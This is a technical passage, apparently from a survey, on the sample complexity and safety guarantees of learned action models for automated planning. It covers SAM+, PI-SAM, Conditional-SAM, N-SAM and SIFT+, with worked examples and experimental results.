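A larger k means less dependence but also fewer samples. The truck example has 531,441 models. With ε = δ = 5 percent and k = 10, 34 episodes of 100 steps provide 340 effective samples, which is enough for the first term. The second term requires β(10) to be below about 1.5 × 10^−10, so almost no dependence can remain after ten steps. If k is set equal to n instead, each episode counts as one sample, the penalty disappears and 324 episodes are needed, the same number that Juba and colleagues' formula gives for whole trajectories.

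SkillWrapper itself can choose among vastly more models. With five objects, five skills and five descriptions that each concern a single object, the bound would require more than 10^15 effective samples. The bound also assumes that the AI model describes every image correctly. It therefore shows that the error eventually goes to zero, but not how much data a robot needs.

The source of the data affected how many problems SkillWrapper solved in experiments. In a simulated kitchen, it solved 74 percent of the easier problems and 40 percent of the harder ones. When Yang and colleagues had it select skills at random and left the rest of the method unchanged, it solved 4 percent of the easier problems and none of the harder ones.

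The ε in this bound also differs from Stern and Juba's, which is a share of problems. Here, ε is the average share of collected steps for which the model is wrong about whether a skill will succeed or whether the resulting state counts as a success. If a model is wrong about 5 percent of steps, and the errors are independent, about 40 percent of ten-step plans contain at least one error.

It could be worse than that, because a planner doesn't visit the same states that appear in the recordings. Stern and colleagues point out that the states it visits depend on the learned model, and that a planner will systematically favor plans that rely on the model's errors if those errors make a goal look easier to reach. A safe model doesn't have errors of this kind.

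## Random outcomes and matching the demonstrator's success rate

The proof that a safe model's plans cannot fail assumes that every action has one certain outcome. If loading a package works only nine times out of ten, even a perfect model can't guarantee that every plan that includes loading will succeed. But a learned model can still avoid overstating a plan's chance of success. Juba and Stern's SAM+ algorithm learns such models. It extends SAM (Safe Action Model), the cautious method described in the previous sections.

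### Why strict safety is lost

Random outcomes don't make preconditions harder to learn, because preconditions must hold every time someone takes the action, even when it doesn't have its usual effect. SAM+ therefore still keeps every fact that was present in all recorded uses of an action as a precondition, and it remains certain that its policies never attempt an impossible action.

The part of the proof about effects fails when outcomes are random. If outcomes are deterministic, a single recording in which a fact stays false after an action shows that the action doesn't make it true, but if they are random, the effect may just not have happened that time. For example, if loading damages the package once in a thousand times, there is about a 90 percent chance that 100 recorded loadings include no damage.

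The headlights argument no longer helps either. It relied on a missed effect already being present before every recorded use, which turns it into a precondition. But "package damaged" was false before and after all 100 loadings, so the cautious learner would leave it out of the effects, and the planner would load packages without expecting damage. More recordings would make a surprise less likely, but no finite number can rule it out.

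### Intervals instead of probabilities

SAM+ doesn't try to decide whether an action has a certain effect. It calculates an interval that very probably contains the effect's true probability.

Take an action and a fact that it might make true. Uses of the action in which the fact already held reveal nothing, so SAM+ ignores them. Let n be the number of remaining uses, and k the number of these after which the fact was true. The interval is

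k/n ± √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ),

where δ′ limits the chance that this particular interval misses the true probability. The formula comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result on how far an average of random quantities strays from its expected value. Steps within a run depend on one another, but the inequality allows for this as long as the chance of each outcome is the same however the run arrived at the action.

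Suppose a robot has to open several doors in a row, and for each door the recordings contain 100 attempts, of which 90 succeeded. With δ′ = 0.001, the interval is 0.90 ± 0.195. The true probability could be as low as 0.705, so the guaranteed chance of getting through three doors is only 0.705³, or 0.35, although the estimate is 0.9³, or 0.73. More attempts with the same success rate narrow the gap:

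| Recorded attempts per door | Margin | Guaranteed for three doors | Guaranteed for ten doors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ± 0.195 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.0195 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | ± 0.00195 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| (Estimate) | | 0.73 | 0.35 |

Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many attempts. The remaining uncertainty also matters more in longer plans, because the planner has to multiply together one lower limit for each door.

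Effects that always or never occurred in the recordings get narrower intervals. If an effect had probability q, the chance of not seeing it in n uses would be (1−q)ⁿ, which is below δ′ once q exceeds ln(1/δ′)/n. So for an effect that never occurred, the interval runs from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n, which is 0.069 for 100 uses and 0.00069 for 10,000. For an effect that always occurred, it runs from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1.

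Even effects that never occurred add to the uncertainty. A loading at B should leave five of the truck world's seven fluents unchanged. After 100 recorded loadings in which none of these five changed, the guaranteed probability that any one of them stays unchanged is still only 0.931. For all five together, it is 0.70.

The planner depends on every interval in the model being right. There are 2|F||A| intervals for |A| actions and |F| fluents, because each action might make each fluent true or make it false. SAM+ therefore sets δ′ to δ/(2|F||A|), so that all the intervals are right at once with probability at least 1−δ. The truck example has 168 intervals, so δ = 5 percent requires a δ′ of about 0.0003. This widens the margin for 100 uses only from 0.195 to 0.21, because the margin depends on the logarithm of δ′.

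### Fetching coffee in the rain

Juba and Stern (2022), in *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models*, apply the algorithm to a robot that must fetch coffee from a shop and deliver it in the office without getting wet. Five fluents describe this world. Without an umbrella, the robot gets wet with probability 0.9 on the way out, and again with probability 0.9 on the way back if it is still dry. There are four kinds of run:

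| Run | Goal reached? | Number in a realistic sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No umbrella, wet on the way out | no | 895 |
| No umbrella, wet on the way back | no | 95 |
| No umbrella, dry both ways | yes | 10 |
| Umbrella | yes | 1,000 |

One run of each kind gives the learner three examples of the robot leaving without an umbrella, and the robot gets wet in one of them. With δ′ = 0.1, the interval for the probability of getting wet is 1/3 ± 0.71, which covers every possible value from 0 to 1. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin shrinks to 0.07, and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.40.

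That interval is narrow but excludes the true probability, 0.9. The formula assumes that chance decides how often each outcome appears in the recordings, and chance would hardly ever produce the four kinds of run in equal numbers. Juba and Stern point out that equal numbers may be unrealistic and repeat the calculation with the counts in the table. With those counts, the robot gets wet in 895 of 1,000 departures, and the estimate is close to the true value.

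### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary planner needs a single probability for each effect, not an interval. Juba and Stern instead use planners that calculate the lowest chance of success each policy could have if every probability lay within its interval, and then pick the policy for which this minimum is highest.

Finding the exact minimum can be hard, so Juba and Stern also give a shortcut that is enough for their proof. For every trajectory that reaches the goal, the planner multiplies the lower limits of all its steps, then adds up the results. The total is never higher than the exact minimum, but it can be much lower. For example, if the robot can try the earlier door with the interval 0.90 ± 0.195 twice, each attempt works with probability 0.705 in the worst case, and the robot gets through with probability 0.913. The shortcut gives only 0.705, because the interval also allows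 the door to open every time. The lower limit for "the first attempt fails" is therefore zero, and the trajectory with a second attempt adds nothing.

Worst-case planning favors actions the demonstrators took often. Suppose another door opened in 8,000 of 10,000 attempts. Its estimate of 0.80 is lower than the first door's 0.90, but the planner chooses it because its lower limit is 0.78, compared with 0.705 for the first door. The planner would use the better door only if it appeared in more recordings.

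### The guarantee of p − ε

With random outcomes, as explained earlier, the standard of comparison is the demonstrator's own success rate p. Juba and Stern prove that, with enough independent trajectories, the policy with the best worst case in the learned model solves a new problem from the same source with probability at least p−ε. If the demonstrator needs L steps on average, "enough" means

m ≥ 4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L² / ( (1−ε)⁴ · ε⁴ ) · ln( 4|F||A| / δ ),

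and the result holds with probability at least 1−2δ over the training sample. One δ is for intervals that miss the true probability, and the other is for samples that happen to contain too few uses of some action.

The planner can also do much better than the demonstrator. In the realistic coffee sample, the demonstrator's success rate p is only about 50 percent, because 990 of the 2,000 runs end with a wet robot. The planner can take the umbrella every time. A run with the umbrella has five steps, and at each step the five fluents behaved the same way in at least 1,000 recorded uses. With δ = 10 percent, the lower limit for each fluent at each step is 0.9934. Multiplying the 25 limits gives a guaranteed success rate of about 85 percent, and the true rate is 100 percent.

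### Where the loss comes from

The proof starts from the demonstrator's policy and changes it only so that it gives up whenever its next action is one the recordings cover too thinly. The changed policy is available in the learned model, so the worst-case success rate of the planner's choice is at least as high. The rest of the proof must show that giving up and the width of the intervals together lower the success rate by at most ε.

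An action is *useful* if it appears in a trajectory with probability at least ε/|A|. The printed definition gives the threshold as 1−ε, which would exclude most actions, but the proofs use the lower one. As in the proof for deterministic outcomes, the rarer actions together appear in at most a fraction ε of trajectories, so a policy that gives up before taking one loses at most that much. The main theorem allows only a quarter of its total ε for this loss. In the truck example with ε = 5 percent, that is 1.25 percentage points, and an action is useful if at least one trajectory in 960 contains it.

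A useful action can still come up in unfamiliar circumstances, where the model has a superfluous precondition or the interval for some fluent is wide. The interval is wide when the fluent was almost always true before the recorded uses, because those uses don't count toward n. Another quarter of ε covers both cases.

**Interval widths.** In all other steps, the intervals have at most some small width w. Each fluent can then take at most w off the guaranteed success rate at each step, so the total loss is roughly

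L · |F| · w.

The loss is w times the number of steps times the number of fluents, so four steps and seven fluents give a loss of 28w. The proof keeps this below half of ε by requiring a w of about 0.0008. Runs twice as long would need intervals half as wide, which would take four times as many recorded uses.

### What a polynomial bound tells

For the truck example, with 12 actions, seven fluents, four steps and ε = δ = 5 percent, the bound is about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ trajectories. Recording that many at one per second would take about 178 million years. When outcomes are certain, the bound is 7,258 trajectories, or 324 with general descriptions.

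Most of this number comes from unfavorable cases that the proof must cover. An interval of width 0.0008 requires about 27 million uses of an action in which the fluent was false beforehand. If every trajectory included such a use for every action and fluent, 27 million trajectories would be enough. But a fluent may be false before only about one in 27,000 uses of an action. With a factor of two for unlucky samples, the requirement becomes about 1.5 × 10¹² trajectories that contain the action. The action itself may appear in only one trajectory in 960, so with another factor of two, the total is 2.8 × 10¹⁵. The constant in the theorem is twice as large as these steps require.

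The bound is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows only as a fixed power of the number of actions, fluents and steps. Doubling the number of fluents multiplies it by a little more than eight. A learner that had to see every action in every state would face twice as many states with each additional fluent, and 100 fluents already allow about 10³⁰ states. A polynomial bound therefore limits how fast the data requirement grows with problem size, but the requirement can still be impractically large for a particular problem, as it plainly is here.

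The bound also does not show that a learner needs so many recordings, since it too has to cover the least helpful demonstrator. In the coffee example, 2,000 runs were enough to guarantee 85 percent.

The intervals depend on the actual counts and are valid for any number of recordings, so a planner can work out a policy's guaranteed success rate before using it. If the rate is too low, the user can collect more demonstrations. The bound on m is not needed for this. It is useful for working out how many demonstrations will certainly be enough when nobody has looked at any of them yet.

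### Single numbers for ordinary planners

Most planners for random worlds read models in PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Description Language, which requires a single probability for each effect. Juba and Stern therefore also produce a model in this form. Each probability is the observed frequency if the effect occurred in some recorded uses but not others, and the midpoint of the interval if it always or never occurred.

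Using the midpoints gives imaginary events a positive probability. After 300 recorded departures without an umbrella, the coffee model gives the robot a 1 percent chance of having coffee as soon as it leaves the office. After only three departures, the interval would run from 0 to 1, so the midpoint would put that chance at 50 percent, and a planner could easily build its policy around getting coffee this way.

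To prevent this, Juba and Stern add preconditions that bar an action in any state where one of its intervals would be too wide. They prove that the model then overstates the success rate of any plan up to a chosen length by a factor of at most 1+ε. If the model predicts an 80 percent success rate and ε is 0.05, the true rate is at least 76 percent.

The completeness guarantee weakens from p−ε to p−3ε and covers only policies that run for at most L/ε steps. The demonstrator takes L steps on average, so at most a share ε of its runs can take more than L/ε steps, and cutting these off lowers its success rate by at most ε. The model may also underestimate a good policy's success rate by ε and overestimate that of the policy the planner chooses by another ε. If the demonstrator succeeds 90 percent of the time and ε is 5 percent, the guaranteed success rate is 75 percent instead of 85 percent.

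The PPDDL version also needs more data than the bound in the theorem. In the truck example, L/ε is 80 steps, and the extra preconditions would make any action with fewer than about 200,000 recorded uses unusable. For effects that sometimes fail, the threshold rises to about 11 billion uses, compared with 27 million in the interval version. Juba and Stern state the same bound on m for both versions, but given these stricter thresholds, the bound for the PPDDL version seems too low by a factor of about 1/ε², which is 400 here.

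### Why failed runs must stay in the recordings

Keeping only successful demonstrations does no harm to safety when outcomes are certain, but it can make the intervals badly wrong when outcomes are random.

Suppose loading works half the time. A demonstrator tries it once in each of 100 runs and gives up if it fails, and someone deletes the 50 failed runs to tidy up the data. Loading worked in all 50 remaining runs, so with δ′ = 0.001, SAM+ computes a lower bound of 0.86 on the probability that it works. For a plan that needs three loadings to work, this bound implies a success rate of at least 64 percent, but the true rate is 12.5 percent.

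More data of the same kind would make the mistake worse, because the interval would narrow toward 100 percent. The learner couldn't detect the mistake, since the remaining runs look exactly like runs from a world where loading always works.

The size of the error depends on what the demonstrator does after a failed attempt. If the demonstrator may try twice, 75 of 100 runs succeed on average. Those 75 runs contain 100 attempts, 75 of which worked, so the estimate is 75 percent. If the demonstrator keeps trying until the package is on board, no run fails and none is deleted, so the estimate approaches the correct 50 percent. A collection of only successful runs is therefore harmless if the demonstrator never failed a run.

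In the coffee example, deleting the failed runs leaves 1,000 runs with an umbrella and ten without, and the robot stayed dry in all ten. With δ = 10 percent, the interval for the probability of getting wet on the way out without an umbrella runs from 0 to 0.66 and misses the true value of 0.9. With ten times as many runs, filtered in the same way, its upper end would fall to 0.07. Going without an umbrella, which saves a step, would then look almost safe, although it succeeds only 1 percent of the time.

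Deleting failed runs also makes the demonstrator appear to succeed every time. Anyone who then puts p = 1 into the theorem will expect the planner to succeed at a rate of 1−ε.

The proof by Juba and Stern goes further than permitting failed runs, because it treats the recorded outcomes of each action as an unfiltered sample. The record must also include the failed step itself. A recorder that stops just before the robot gets wet introduces the same error as deleting the run. By contrast, selecting runs by something that was settled before they began, such as the goal, leaves the intervals correct, although it may reduce the number of problems that the planner can solve. (Neural networks that learn to act from runs labeled with their outcomes can mistake luck for skill in a similar way, as a later section explains.)

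### Effects that come together

SAM+ learns a separate probability for each fluent, and Juba and Stern multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a complete outcome. This is correct only if the fluents change independently given the state before the action.

Assuming independent effects greatly reduces how many numbers must be learned. Without this assumption, an action could have a different distribution over next states in each state, so a full description would need |A| · 2^|F| · (2^|F| − 1) numbers. That is 195,072 in the truck example and more than 10¹³ with 20 fluents. With it, the truck example needs only 168.

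But even a simple loading violates the assumption. A successful loading puts the package on the truck and at the same time removes it from B, while a failed one changes nothing. Each of the two changes happens 90 percent of the time, so the independent model predicts the following:

| Outcome of loading at B | True probability | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the truck, no longer at B | 90% | 81% |
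| On the truck and still at B | 0% | 9% |
| Neither on the truck nor at B | 0% | 9% |
| Nothing changes | 10% | 1% |

In this model, 9 percent of loadings make the package vanish, and a retry can't bring it back. The model therefore predicts that, with one retry allowed, the package ends up on the truck about 91 percent of the time. The true figure is 99 percent.

Here the model is too pessimistic, but it can also be too optimistic, and then it is unsafe. Suppose a drinks machine dispenses coffee half the time and tea the other half, but never both. If the goal is to get both drinks from a single press, the independent model predicts success 25 percent of the time, while the true rate is zero. More recordings don't help, because the separate probabilities of one half are already correct.

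Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling described the problem long before SAM+. They observed that uncertain effects are rarely independent, and that an action usually has only a few possible outcomes, such as succeeding or having no effect. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011) presents learned rules of this kind that are rich enough for planning in a physically simulated world of blocks. These methods can learn from noisier data than SAM+ can, but Juba and Stern note that they have no theoretical guarantee.

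As a remedy, Juba and Stern also suggest treating each group of interdependent fluents as a single variable with several values. For example, the two-variable description of the truck world already has a single variable for the package's location. Loading changes this variable from "B" to "on the truck" with probability 0.9, and no impossible combinations arise. This approach works only if the groups are small and someone knows which fluents belong together.

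Deng and Juba drop the independence assumption and instead assume that each action has only a few joint outcomes. Each outcome has its own probability and can change any number of fluents at once. Loading at B has two outcomes, "on the truck and no longer at B" with probability 0.9 and "no change" with probability 0.1. The drinks machine also has two. Many standard test domains for planning under uncertainty fit this description.

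Learning joint outcomes is harder than counting changes, because a recording shows only the part of an outcome that differs from the previous state. Suppose pressing a button always turns on the light, and half the time it also opens the door. If the door was already open, the two outcomes look the same. A learner can tell them apart only from recordings in which the door was closed. Without them, it can't tell what the button does when the door is closed.

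Such gaps don't endanger safety, because Deng and Juba's learner permits an action only where its model of the outcomes is accurate. The model is also approximately complete for the goals that the demonstrations achieve. Learning takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of trajectories if the number of outcomes per action is bounded by a constant.

That condition excludes some actions that SAM+ handles easily. If a switch turns on ten lamps and each lamp fails independently, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint outcomes, and each additional lamp doubles the number. SAM+ needs only one probability per lamp. A model class could cover both the switch and the drinks machine by letting an action's effects fall into several independent groups, each with a few joint outcomes. In 2022, Juba and Stern listed as an open problem whether such models can be learned efficiently.

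## Hidden facts, conditional effects and numbers: the added demand for demonstrations

The figure of 324 trajectories for the truck example is based on the assumptions that the recordings show every fact, that each action always has the same effects, and that every fact is either true or false. Real demonstrations often violate these assumptions. Sensors drop out, a medicine harms only some patients, and a truck's fuel level is a number. Safe learners exist for each case as long as outcomes are certain, but they need more demonstrations before refusals become rare, and no number of demonstrations is enough for some numeric preconditions.

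### Facts missing from the recordings

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, study recordings in which some facts are marked as unknown in some states and all other values are correct. Missing values are a milder problem than the misreadings described earlier, because they are marked and don't lead the learner to delete a true precondition by mistake.

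A fact that is unknown in every recorded state still makes safe learning impossible. Suppose no recording shows whether the truck's headlights are on. It could be that every action requires them to be on and they were on throughout, or that every action requires them to be off and they were off throughout. Both models fit the recordings, and in any new problem one of them forbids every action. A safe planner must therefore refuse every problem that takes any action to solve, even if the headlights are irrelevant.

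Le and colleagues' first learner, PI-SAM (Partial Information SAM), applies the usual cautious rules, but only to facts that are visible both before and after an action. If a recording shows that the headlights were off before a move but doesn't show them afterwards, the move clearly doesn't require them to be on, but it may have switched them on. A model that dropped the precondition without listing this effect would wrongly predict that they stay off. PI-SAM therefore keeps the precondition, and its model is safe whichever facts are missing from the recordings.

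To limit refusals, Le and colleagues assume *bounded concealment*. Whenever the demonstrator takes an action while some fact that it doesn't require is false, the recording must show that fact both before and after with probability at least η. The number of trajectories needed is then

m ≥ (1/(εη)) · (2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln(1/δ)).

This is the bound for fully visible states, divided by η. If states are fully visible, a share ε of the training trajectories would contradict an unnecessary precondition that blocks a share ε of demonstrations. If some facts are hidden, only a share εη is certain to contradict it.

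Suppose each fact is hidden with probability α, independently in every state. It is then visible both times with probability η = (1−α)². (The paper prints α², which is the probability that it is hidden both times.) With general descriptions and ε = δ = 5 percent, the truck example needs the following numbers:

| Chance that a fact is hidden | η | Trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 324 |
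| 10% | 0.81 | 400 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 661 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1,295 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 32,359 |

Experiments in five standard planning domains agree well with the factor 1/η. When each fact was visible 30 percent of the time, PI-SAM needed about nine to eleven times as many recorded steps to learn the preconditions as with full visibility. At 10 percent, it needed 89 to 95 times as many. The formula predicts factors of 11 and 100. (The paper sometimes calls these percentages masking rates, but the results fit better if they are the chance of seeing a fact.)

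When a sensor works matters more than how often it works. A camera that can detect headlights only when they are on may report them correctly in 99 percent of states. But it never reports that they are off, so η is zero, and PI-SAM never learns that the truck can drive with them off.

### Evidence spread over several steps

PI-SAM ignores evidence that a more thorough learner could use. Suppose one recording shows the headlights off before a move, another shows them off after a move, and a third shows them on after a move. In each case the headlights' state on the other side of the move is hidden, so PI-SAM learns nothing about the headlights.

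Le and colleagues' extended learner, EPI-SAM, combines the three observations. Moving can't switch the headlights on, because they are sometimes off afterwards, and it can't switch them off, because they are sometimes on afterwards. The first recording also shows that they don't have to be on for a move. EPI-SAM can therefore delete that precondition, although no recording shows the headlights both before and after a move.

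It can also reason across longer gaps. Suppose the headlights are off, the truck moves and then loads, and the headlights are on when they are next visible. At least one of the two actions must have switched them on. Loading came last, so it can't have switched them off. If moving switches them off, loading must switch them on.

An ordinary action model cannot express "one of these two actions has this effect". EPI-SAM passes the remaining possibilities to a *conformant planner*, which looks for a sequence of actions that works in all of them. If the goal is to have the headlights on, and other recordings show that neither action depends on them, the plan can be to move and then load. Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve more problems from the same recordings. Learning takes polynomial time, but planning can be much harder because the planner must consider every possibility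 at once.

They also compared PI-SAM with FAMA, the earlier learner without a safety guarantee, in ten domains. With 30 percent of facts visible, PI-SAM's models never allowed an impossible step, while in seven domains between 10 and 23 percent of the steps that FAMA's models allowed were impossible. PI-SAM's models also allowed at least as many of the possible steps as FAMA's in every domain. With 10 percent of facts visible, FAMA's models allowed more of the possible steps in three domains and PI-SAM's in two. A simplified version of EPI-SAM did slightly better than PI-SAM overall.

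The comparison used at most ten trajectories per domain, because the researchers stopped adding data when FAMA's results began to decline or FAMA reached a one-minute limit. They also evaluated individual steps, so the results don't measure how many problems a planner would have solved with each model.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The reaction is a *conditional effect*, an effect that occurs only if some condition holds before the action.

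Conditions that combine several facts can make the basic cautious learner unsafe. Suppose the reaction occurs only in tired patients with the rare blood type. One recording shows the medicine given to a well-rested patient with the rare blood type, and another shows it given to a tired patient with a common one. Neither patient has a reaction. The learner concludes that neither a common blood type nor enough sleep is a precondition, so it permits the medicine for a tired patient with the rare blood type.

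Conditional-SAM, the learner that Mordoch and colleagues propose, avoids this if it is given n, the largest number of facts that a condition can contain. For each action and each possible change, it lists every combination of up to n facts that might trigger the change. When the change doesn't occur, it crosses out every combination that held beforehand. When the change does occur, it crosses out every combination that didn't hold beforehand. The second rule assumes that each change has only one trigger per action.

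The learned model permits an action when none of the remaining combinations holds, or when the change would make no difference. Once a recording has shown the change, the model also permits the action when all the remaining combinations hold. In the example, "rare blood type and too little sleep" is still on the list, so the planner won't give the medicine to a patient with both.

Crossing out so many combinations takes a lot of data. The bound is

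m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ) ),

where e is about 2.718. For ten fluents, five actions and ε = δ = 5 percent, it gives these numbers:

| Facts per condition | Possible conditions | Bound | Bound with the exact count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conditional effects | – | 2,260 | – |
| Up to 1 | 21 | 77,000 | 30,000 |
| Up to 2 | 201 | 1.0 million | 280,000 |
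| Up to 3 | 1,161 | 8.3 million | 1.6 million |

The proof again counts possible wrong models. For each action and change, each condition may or may not still be on the list, so the number of models grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The printed formula also replaces the number of conditions with a simpler but larger expression. The last column uses the exact count from the proof.

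### Why every safe learner needs so many

Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this growth. Their proof describes a world with no conditional effects, where a safe learner must still rule out a huge number of possible ones.

A small version has ten flags, ten warning lights and five actions, each of which makes its own fact true and does nothing else. At the start of each problem, two randomly chosen flags are up and all the lights are on except one, also chosen at random. In 80 percent of problems there is nothing to do. In the rest, the goal is to make one particular action's fact true without turning on the dark light or making any other action's fact true. The demonstrator takes the right action, which always works.

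The learner doesn't know that the actions never affect the lights. For all it knows, the third action turns on light 4 whenever flags 2 and 7 are up. A recording can rule this out only if it contains that action taken with both flags up and light 4 off. Otherwise, either the condition doesn't hold or the light is already on, and nobody can tell whether the action would have turned it on. A safe planner must therefore refuse every combination of action, flags and unlit light that it hasn't seen. The other actions don't help, because each makes a wrong fact true.

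There are 5 × 45 × 10, or 2,250, equally likely combinations. They matter in only 20 percent of problems, so to keep refusals below 5 percent of all problems, the learner must have seen at least three quarters of the combinations, or 1,688. Only one run in five shows a combination, so this takes about 8,440 runs if no combination repeats and about 15,600 with the usual repetitions. Without repetitions, it would take 1,875 runs with one flag up instead of two, and 22,500 with three.

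In general, every learner that guarantees safety needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) · ( |F||A| · (|F|/3n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ) )

trajectories in the worst case. For a fixed n, this grows with the number of fluents and actions at the same rate as Conditional-SAM's bound. The constants are far apart, though. For the world with two flags up, Conditional-SAM's bound is about 19 million.

A learner that assumes the simplest explanation is true would learn this world from a few runs, but it would be wrong in a world where the third action does turn on light 4.

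### A hundred actions or eighty trajectories

Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM in six domains with up to about 80 training trajectories, far fewer than the bound requires. Jewett and colleagues later ran it in the same domains with only 100 expert actions, and compared it with OHCAM, their learner that selects its own actions. OHCAM starts with simple conditions and adds facts to them only when the data call for it. The table shows the share of test problems solved:

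| Domain | Facts per condition | Conditional-SAM, up to 80 trajectories | Conditional-SAM, 100 actions | OHCAM, 100 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite | 1 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Maintenance | 1 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Miconic | 2 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| CityCar | 1 | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Briefcase | 1 | 16% | 60% | 100% |
| Nurikabe | 3 | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The two sets of experiments used different test problems and planners, so a row doesn't show the effect of more data alone.

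With 80 trajectories, scores in CityCar and Briefcase were low because the learned preconditions were too long and complicated for the planners, not because there were too few demonstrations. In both domains, the learned model permitted at least 99 percent of the possible actions in the test. The planners ran out of time on every unsolved CityCar problem and used too much memory or other resources on 59 percent of the Briefcase problems. In CityCar, more data even reduced the number of problems solved. After a single trajectory, the model still lacked the action for destroying roads, and the planners solved more problems without it.

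With 100 actions, by contrast, Conditional-SAM had too little data for the larger domains. Jewett and colleagues also set n to three for every domain, so the learner had to rule out three-fact conditions even in domains that have none.

Choosing simple explanations gives OHCAM much of its advantage, but it also gives up the safety guarantee. For example, if no recorded patient had an allergic reaction, the simplest hypothesis is that the medicine never causes one. Jewett and colleagues prove that their search finds the hypothesis with the best score for the data, but not how often a plan based on that hypothesis will reach its goal.

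### Amounts instead of true-or-false facts

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* extends the cautious method to quantities such as fuel or money. Its learner, N-SAM, assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, such as fuel being at least 10, or twice the load plus the fuel being at most 50. Under this assumption, an action that is possible for two sets of values is also possible for every set on the straight line between them. N-SAM therefore permits the action anywhere inside the *convex hull* of the recorded values, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. It learns the effects by linear regression.

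For a single quantity, the hull is an interval. If the truck has driven with 20 and with 60 liters of fuel, the model allows it to drive with any amount in between, but not with 70 liters, because the demonstrations don't rule out an upper limit below 70.

Learning one interval takes a modest number of demonstrations. Suppose each trajectory contains one drive with a randomly drawn fuel level. The learner will refuse at most 5 percent of future drives once it has seen a level among the lowest 2.5 percent and one among the highest 2.5 percent. After 146 trajectories, the probability that it has seen both is at least 95 percent. For two quantities, each with its own lower and upper limit, the same calculation gives 349 trajectories, provided the learner knows the limits are separate.

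When a precondition links two quantities, however, the number of demonstrations needed has no finite bound in the worst case. A learner cannot safely learn even a condition as simple as x ≤ y if it is told only that the condition is some linear inequality.

For example, if we plot load against fuel for each recorded drive and all the points lie on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. Any new point on the circle lies outside the hull, and a straight line can separate it from all the old points. That line might be the true limit, so a safe learner has to refuse practically every new problem, even after a million demonstrations.

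Demonstrations don't usually form a circle in practice, but N-SAM also has a more common problem. If an action has k relevant quantities, N-SAM permits it only when the demonstrations include at least k + 1 points that span all k dimensions. In a farming domain, moving workers involves three quantities: the number of workers on each of two farms and the cost. N-SAM therefore needs four points, but the demonstrations contained only three, (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0), so it bars the action.

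The second farm had no workers in any of these recordings, so an improved version, N-SAM*, makes this a precondition and permits the move anywhere in the flat triangle between the three points. It can learn an action from a single demonstration, but then permits it only with exactly the same values. No safe learner can permit more from the same data. In Zenotravel, an air travel domain, after a few trajectories planners could solve 75 percent of test problems with N-SAM*'s model and none with N-SAM's.

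After 60 to 80 trajectories, the safe models still permitted only 65 percent of the possible actions tested in Zenotravel, 13 percent in Satellite and 3 percent in a Minecraft task. These figures probably understate how useful the models are for solving similar problems, because many of the test states came from random actions, which can produce amounts that no purposeful demonstrator would reach.

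Some of the restrictions came from coincidences in the demonstrations. For example, in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, the model required a rover to have soil equipment before it could transmit rock data.

PlanMiner, a numeric learner without a safety guarantee, permitted far more actions and usually solved more problems in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers. But its plans contained impossible actions for 31 percent of test problems in Counters, 75 percent in Farmland and 100 percent in Sailing. N-SAM and N-SAM* produced no such plans in any domain.

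Rounding errors, which the safety proof doesn't cover, can add up over a plan and push it past a limit. If each step adds an error of at most 0.0001 and plans have at most 100 steps, the recorded values must stay at least 0.01 inside the true limits for the plans to stay executable. Even then, the plans aren't guaranteed to reach goals that involve numbers. In Zenotravel, the researchers expected lower success rates with only one or two decimal places, while going from four to eight didn't noticeably improve the results.

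### Learning from little more than action names

In a sliding-tile puzzle, a person would naturally record a move as "up", without naming the tile or the cells involved. Most learners need those names. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) recovers them with an algorithm called SYNTH, which searches for descriptions that pick out exactly one object each time, such as "the blank cell", "the cell above it" and "the tile in that cell". SYNTH still needs data on where the tiles are.

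*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) presents SIFT+, an algorithm that learns only from sequences of actions, which name on average 55 percent of the objects that a full description would. In a world of blocks, SIFT+ can discover the hidden fact "holding block x" because picking up or unstacking a block makes it true, and dropping or stacking the block makes it false. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, also uses a few visible facts.

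This does not contradict the result that a single fact hidden throughout makes safe learning impossible, because Gösgens and colleagues make different assumptions. They require every effect to change something, so an action that makes a fact true can be used only when the fact is false. When they compare the learned model with the true one, they also ignore facts that no action changes. This rules out cases such as headlights that must be on for every action and that stay on forever.

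Their theorems also give a different guarantee, that under certain conditions some finite set of recordings is enough to learn a model equivalent to the true one. Jansen and colleagues prove the same kind of result for SYNTH. But neither paper gives an ε or δ, or the number of randomly drawn recordings likely to be enough, so the theorems don't give the probability of reaching a new goal from a particular collection of demonstrations.

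SIFT+ and SYNTH+ learned from recordings of roughly 1,000 to 61,000 steps, and their models correctly classified every test sequence as possible or impossible. SYNTH also learned correct models in every domain, but Jansen and colleagues chose recordings long enough and training problems large enough for it to do so. With shorter recordings or smaller problems, it could learn wrong models. For example, one version of the sliding-tile puzzle required a five-by-five board.

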